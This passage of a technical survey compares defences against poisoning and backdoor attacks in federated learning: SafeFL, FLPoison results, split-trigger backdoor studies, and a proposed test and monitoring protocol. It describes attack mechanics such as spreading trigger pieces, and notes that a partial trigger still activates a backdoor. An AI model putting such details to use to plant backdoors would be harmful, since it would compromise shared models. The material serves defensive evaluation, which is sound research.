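Raising the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST lowered accuracy under model poisoning by about 35 percent with Krum, 20 percent with FLAME and 1 percent with DnC. Under data poisoning, DnC and FLTrust deteriorated most and FLAME least. The benchmark includes no autoencoder-based detector. Its closest method to FedNIA is DeepSight, which combines outputs on random inputs with measurements of the updates.

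### SafeFL: testing models on synthetic data

Dou and colleagues compared their own detector, SafeFL, with seven other detectors and three robust rules on five image datasets. SafeFL tests client models on examples that the server creates itself. During the opening rounds, the server clusters the client models, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting global model. It then creates 100 synthetic examples, with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Starting from a saved model $w_a$, it trains on these examples for 15 steps to reach a model $\hat{w}$, and adjusts the examples to solve

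$$\min_{X,\,Y}\ \lVert \hat{w} - w_{a+15} \rVert^2$$

where $w_{a+15}$ is the global model that real training reached 15 rounds later. The server repeats this adjustment 5,000 to 10,000 times, each time from a randomly chosen saved model.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and its loss on an example $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$. If the global model moved from 0 to 2 in one step with a learning rate of 0.5, the synthetic example must be 4, because 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2. A client model at 3 has a loss of 0.5 on this example, while one at −5 has a loss of 40.5. But if attackers had pushed the early global model from 0 to −2, the synthetic example would be −4. The client at −5 would then have a loss of 0.5, and the one at 3 a loss of 24.5.

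In later rounds, the server computes every client model's loss on the synthetic examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the clients whose loss is no higher than the median. The other, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster.

Two of the competing detectors were FreqFed, which analyses the frequencies in each update, and BackdoorIndicator, which adds an extra task on unrelated data to the global model and checks how client models perform on it. In the main tests, 30 percent of clients were attackers. Under an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator classified 73 percent of clients correctly, DeepSight 88 percent, FreqFed 89 percent and SafeFL-CL 100 percent. Under a backdoor attack that splits the trigger among several clients, BackdoorIndicator also classified every client correctly, as expected of a detector built for backdoors.

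The paper's error rates match its accuracy figures only if the false positive and false negative columns are swapped. In one test, FLDetector is listed with an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0. Those rates would mean that it excluded every honest client and caught every attacker, which would give an accuracy of 0.30. Swapping them would mean that it flagged nobody, which gives the listed 0.70. The next table, which covers an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, therefore swaps the two columns. Its last column shows the attacker share after detection, calculated with the earlier formula.

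| Detector | Clients classified correctly | Attackers missed | Honest clients excluded | Attacker share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 77% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 71% | 45% | 22% | 20% |
| FreqFed | 82% | 27% | 14% | 12% |
| SafeFL-CL | 95% | 3% | 6% | 1% |

BackdoorIndicator's detection accuracy of 71 percent is barely above the 70 percent for flagging nobody, yet it cut the attacker share from 30 to 20 percent, so detection accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a defence works. Across the five datasets, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 72 to 81 percent for DeepSight, 67 to 89 percent for BackdoorIndicator, 73 to 87 percent for FreqFed and 94 to 97 percent for SafeFL-CL.

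The same experiments compare detectors directly with robust rules. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent. In the mixed attack, some attackers lower accuracy while others plant a backdoor.

| Defence | Success of an enlarged backdoor | Success of a split backdoor | Accuracy under the mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 75 | 24 | 22 |
| Trimmed mean | 81 | 24 | 16 |
| Krum | 8 | 16 | 9 |
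| DeepSight | 17 | 15 | 49 |
| SafeFL-CL | 3 | 5 | 83 |

DeepSight beat the median and the trimmed mean on all three measures here. In FLPoison, the median was more accurate than DeepSight under model poisoning, but DeepSight was better at stopping backdoors on MNIST with similar clients. Which of these two defences performs better depends on the attack and the settings.

There are two reasons to be cautious about SafeFL's lead. Its default split puts clients into groups with nearly identical data, which Khan and colleagues found makes defence easier. Also, the attacker in these tests knew every client's model and the aggregation rule, but the threat model does not mention the synthetic examples. The server sends the global models used to create those examples to all clients, so an attacker could also save them and try to create similar examples.

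SafeFL also depends on choices that an operator could not check without knowing who the attackers are. When Dou and colleagues clustered the losses with a different algorithm, DBSCAN, detection accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 100 to 70 percent, no better than flagging nobody. Under the mixed attack, increasing the number of synthetic examples from 10 to 150 raised accuracy from 72 to 98 percent.

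### What 50 defence papers tested

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that many tested under conditions that can make a weak defence look strong. About 30 percent relied on MNIST, and about 50 percent used identically distributed client data. About 40 percent used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, and about 40 percent used FedSGD. Few tested large populations of devices or reported results for individual clients.

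FLPoison shows how much such choices affect the results. Under model poisoning on MNIST, the median gave an accuracy of about 89 percent when clients were similar and 56 percent when they differed from each other.

The choice of training algorithm has a less consistent effect. Khan and colleagues recommend fast algorithms such as FedAvg because they give attackers less time to do damage, and FLPoison's results support this for attacks that lower accuracy. But most of the backdoors it tested worked better with FedOpt. Neurotoxin, for example, hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. On MNIST with similar clients, it succeeded 15 percent of the time with FedSGD and 75 percent with FedOpt. A fair test should therefore use the algorithm the operator intends to deploy.

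The test should include simple attacks, though Khan and colleagues are right that they are not enough on their own. In FLPoison, random noise and reversed signs did more damage on CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences, than several attacks that optimise their updates to escape detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some outlier detectors fail against such large disturbances because they have no robust statistic as a fallback.

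Accuracy for individual clients can be lower than the overall figure. With the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, an attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82 to 66 percent, and most clients ended up below 66. The same researchers found that common classes can lose less accuracy in an attack. On CIFAR-10 with balanced classes, accuracy on one class fell from 75.8 to 17.3 percent. When that class had ten times as many training images as any other, its accuracy fell only from 86.2 to 64.3 percent.

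The tests of FedCLEAN, LayerCAM-AE and FedNIA described earlier have similar gaps, mainly in their choice of attacks.

### More attackers or a split trigger?

Many papers test defences against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each attacker trains on one piece of a trigger. Splitting the trigger is reputed to make the backdoor stronger and harder to detect. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the original comparison changed two things at once, because it compared several attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with a single attacker who had the whole trigger.

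A set of 875 paired training runs separated the effect of having more attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. One arm had a single attacker with the full trigger, another had four attackers who each used the full trigger, and a third had four attackers who each used one piece of it. The clients, data and sampling order were the same in every arm. In the main setting, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round.

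Adding attackers raised the success rate for every random starting point tested, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit attacks had the same opportunity for tuning. A single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who sent one each. The attack's reported strength therefore comes mainly from the number of poisoned updates.

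Splitting the trigger helps the attacker when the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10, 100 honest rounds after the attack ended, the split trigger was 9.6 points weaker than the full one in the usual compact layout, but 16.6 points stronger when the pieces were in the four corners of the image. Testing a defence only on the compact layout therefore uses an easier version of the attack.

Testing only the full trigger also misses part of the backdoor. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86 percent as well as the full trigger, compared with 19 percent in models trained on the full trigger. An attacker could activate the backdoor with a quarter of the pattern. None of the 15 papers Lian, Zeng and Wang examined that use DBA as a test checked whether single pieces still worked.

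Their tests of defences also show that catching attackers is different from preventing harm. The table gives results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 for four attackers who use the full trigger.

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 100 | 71 | 87 |
| FLTrust | 64 | 21 | 86 |
| FLAME | 22 | 28 | 82 |
| Multi-Krum | 5 | 9 | 84 |

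FLTrust accepted almost three times the share of malicious updates that FLAME did but ended with a weaker backdoor, because it rescales updates and gives less weight to those that point away from its own update. Clipping with mild noise failed even though only 4 percent of clients were malicious. Limiting the length of updates is therefore weak protection on its own against attackers who repeatedly send updates of ordinary size.

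### The three approaches side by side

FLPoison and the SafeFL experiments both compare DeepSight with the median and the trimmed mean, but neither includes an autoencoder detector. FedNIA's ranking appears to leave out both the median and the trimmed mean. The best comparisons for autoencoders are indirect, such as those with Krum or the geometric median in the papers that introduced the detectors.

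There is also little evidence on language models. FLPoison, the SafeFL study and the DBA study all use image classifiers. DeepSight's evaluation does include a word-suggestion model, but it had only 20 million parameters. Lian, Zeng and Wang list text triggers as an open problem in federated instruction tuning, where clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions.

The table combines these results with those of earlier sections. FedNIA appears under activations because it needs only noise, although it also uses an autoencoder.

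| | Median and trimmed mean | Activations or outputs on noise | Autoencoder on parameters, images or heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the server needs | None | Random noise | From none to 250 labelled images |
| Attackers tolerated | Under half for the median, up to the trimmed fraction for the trimmed mean; protection weakens earlier | Under 20 percent for FedNIA with λ = 2; an honest majority for DeepSight | No general guarantee; most tests used at most 30 percent |
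| Strong cases | Extreme updates, clients with similar data | Poisoned data, simple backdoors | Reversed, noisy or enlarged updates |
| Weak cases | Small coordinated shifts, rare data, backdoors | Updates crafted to look normal on noise, very different clients | Attackers who know the score, poisoned training data for the autoencoder |
| Server cost | Low | 100 inputs per client and an autoencoder for FedNIA; 60,000 inputs per client for DeepSight | One autoencoder, or a new one every round |
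| Evidence | Proofs for simplified training and many independent tests | Independent tests of DeepSight with mixed results; only its authors' tests for FedNIA | Mostly the developers' own tests on small images |

The robust aggregation rules have more documented failures than the detectors partly because far more researchers have attacked them, so a detector's shorter list of known failures should not count in its favour.

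### A test protocol

An operator can compare defences in a simulation before deployment, using a public dataset that resembles the real task. The simulation has a test set for measuring results, but the defences must not use it.

1. **Copy the deployment.** Use the planned training algorithm, number of clients per round and sampling method. Test at least one split in which clients differ sharply, such as a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1 or data from real users, and do not rely on MNIST alone.
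2. **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose thresholds and trimming fractions from information the real server will have. Evaluate the model after a preset number of rounds, because a server without a test set cannot pick the best round.
3. **Include simple baselines.** Run plain averaging, norm clipping, the median and the trimmed mean on the same clients, with the same random choices as the detector.
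4. **Vary the attackers.** Test with none, with the expected share and with the largest number a round might plausibly contain. Record how many take part in each round as well as their share of the population.
5. **Use simple, strong and adaptive attacks.** Include noise and reversed signs, coordinated small shifts, a backdoor and an attack that knows how the detector computes its score. Tune each attack separately against each defence.
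6. **Test backdoors properly.** Compare split triggers with full triggers used by the same number of attackers, try pieces that are close together and far apart, and measure single pieces as well as the whole. Exclude images that already belong to the target class, and measure again after 100 honest rounds.
7. **Report harm as well as detection.** Give accuracy by class and by client, attack success, the shares of attackers accepted and honest clients excluded, and the server's running time.
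8. **Repeat with several seeds.** Publish each result, because a backdoor often either takes hold or fails completely, and an average hides this.

With only five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even if one defence beats another in all five. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce such agreement. A win in a sixth seed would lower it to 0.031.

The run without attackers is as important as the others. It shows how many honest clients a detector excludes and provides the error rates needed to interpret the detector's behaviour later. It also shows how much a robust rule reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

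### Monitoring without a test set

After deployment, the server can no longer measure accuracy or attack success, but it can watch for changes. A cautious way to start is to run a new detector in shadow mode, where the server records which clients the detector would exclude but keeps using its existing rule. If the false exclusion rate in the clean simulation was 2.3 percent, 100 rounds of 50 clients should produce about 115 flags. If errors are independent, more than about 140 flags would be unusual, and would suggest either that attackers have joined or that the simulation did not resemble the real clients.

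The server can also compute the coordinate-wise median and track its distance from the average of the updates the detector accepts. This comparison detects gross failures but not small coordinated shifts. In the earlier example with seven clients, suppose the detector misses both attackers. If they send −10, the average is −2.14 and the median is 0.9, a gap of 3.04. If they send 0.79, the average is 0.94 and the gap is only 0.04.

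The client accuracy reports described earlier are probably the only direct measure of usefulness the server will get. The server can limit the effect of false reports by using the median to track the overall trend and looking separately at clients whose results have suddenly worsened.

None of these signals can rule out a backdoor, because honest clients' data do not contain the trigger. Planting known attackers in copies of past rounds, as described earlier, tests whether the detector still works as the model changes, but it cannot show whether a real attacker has already succeeded.

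### Running a detector before a robust rule

Applying a robust aggregation rule after the detector limits the damage from attackers the detector misses. Zhang and colleagues recommend building robust statistics into outlier detection, as FLAME does by clustering updates and then clipping them. In FLPoison's tests with poisoned data, FLAME was the only defence in the table that kept average attack success at or below 35 percent in every column. However, Dou and colleagues found that it has a high rate of false exclusions.

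A good detector leaves fewer malicious updates for the server to aggregate. Suppose 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server uses the geometric median with equal weights. The bound in Pillutla and colleagues' paper then puts the result at most 3.5 times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update. If a detector first removes 12 attackers and two honest clients, the factor falls to 2.2.

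A bad detector has the opposite effect. With the error rates FLDetector had under an adaptive attack on MNIST with FedSGD, all 15 attackers but only 19 of the 35 honest clients would remain, and the factor would rise to 9.5. If the detector excluded four more honest clients, attackers would make up half of the round and there would be no limit.

Running the detector before the trimmed mean can also leave fewer values to average. In a round of 50 clients, the safe bound on attackers calculated earlier was 17. If the detector removes eight clients, all eight could be honest, so the bound for the remaining 42 is still 17. Trimming 17 values from each end then leaves eight values per parameter, compared with 16 without the detector. The operator can trim less only by trusting the detector, which defeats the purpose of having a second defence. The median avoids this choice because it has no trimming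 fraction to set.

Using two defences in sequence can also give honest clients two chances to be excluded. A detector may correctly keep two clients with a rare class, but the median will then ignore their updates because the other five clients send similar values that differ from theirs. Clipping and averaging after detection, as in DeepSight, would keep some of their contribution but give missed attackers more influence than the median does. Clipping and averaging is a reasonable choice for a consortium that expects one or two bad members and needs to keep rare cases.

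The operator should test the detector and the aggregation rule together under attack, whichever rule is used, because the detector changes the mix of clients whose updates reach the rule. The detector is worth keeping only if the combination does better than the rule alone, including against an attacker who knows about both.
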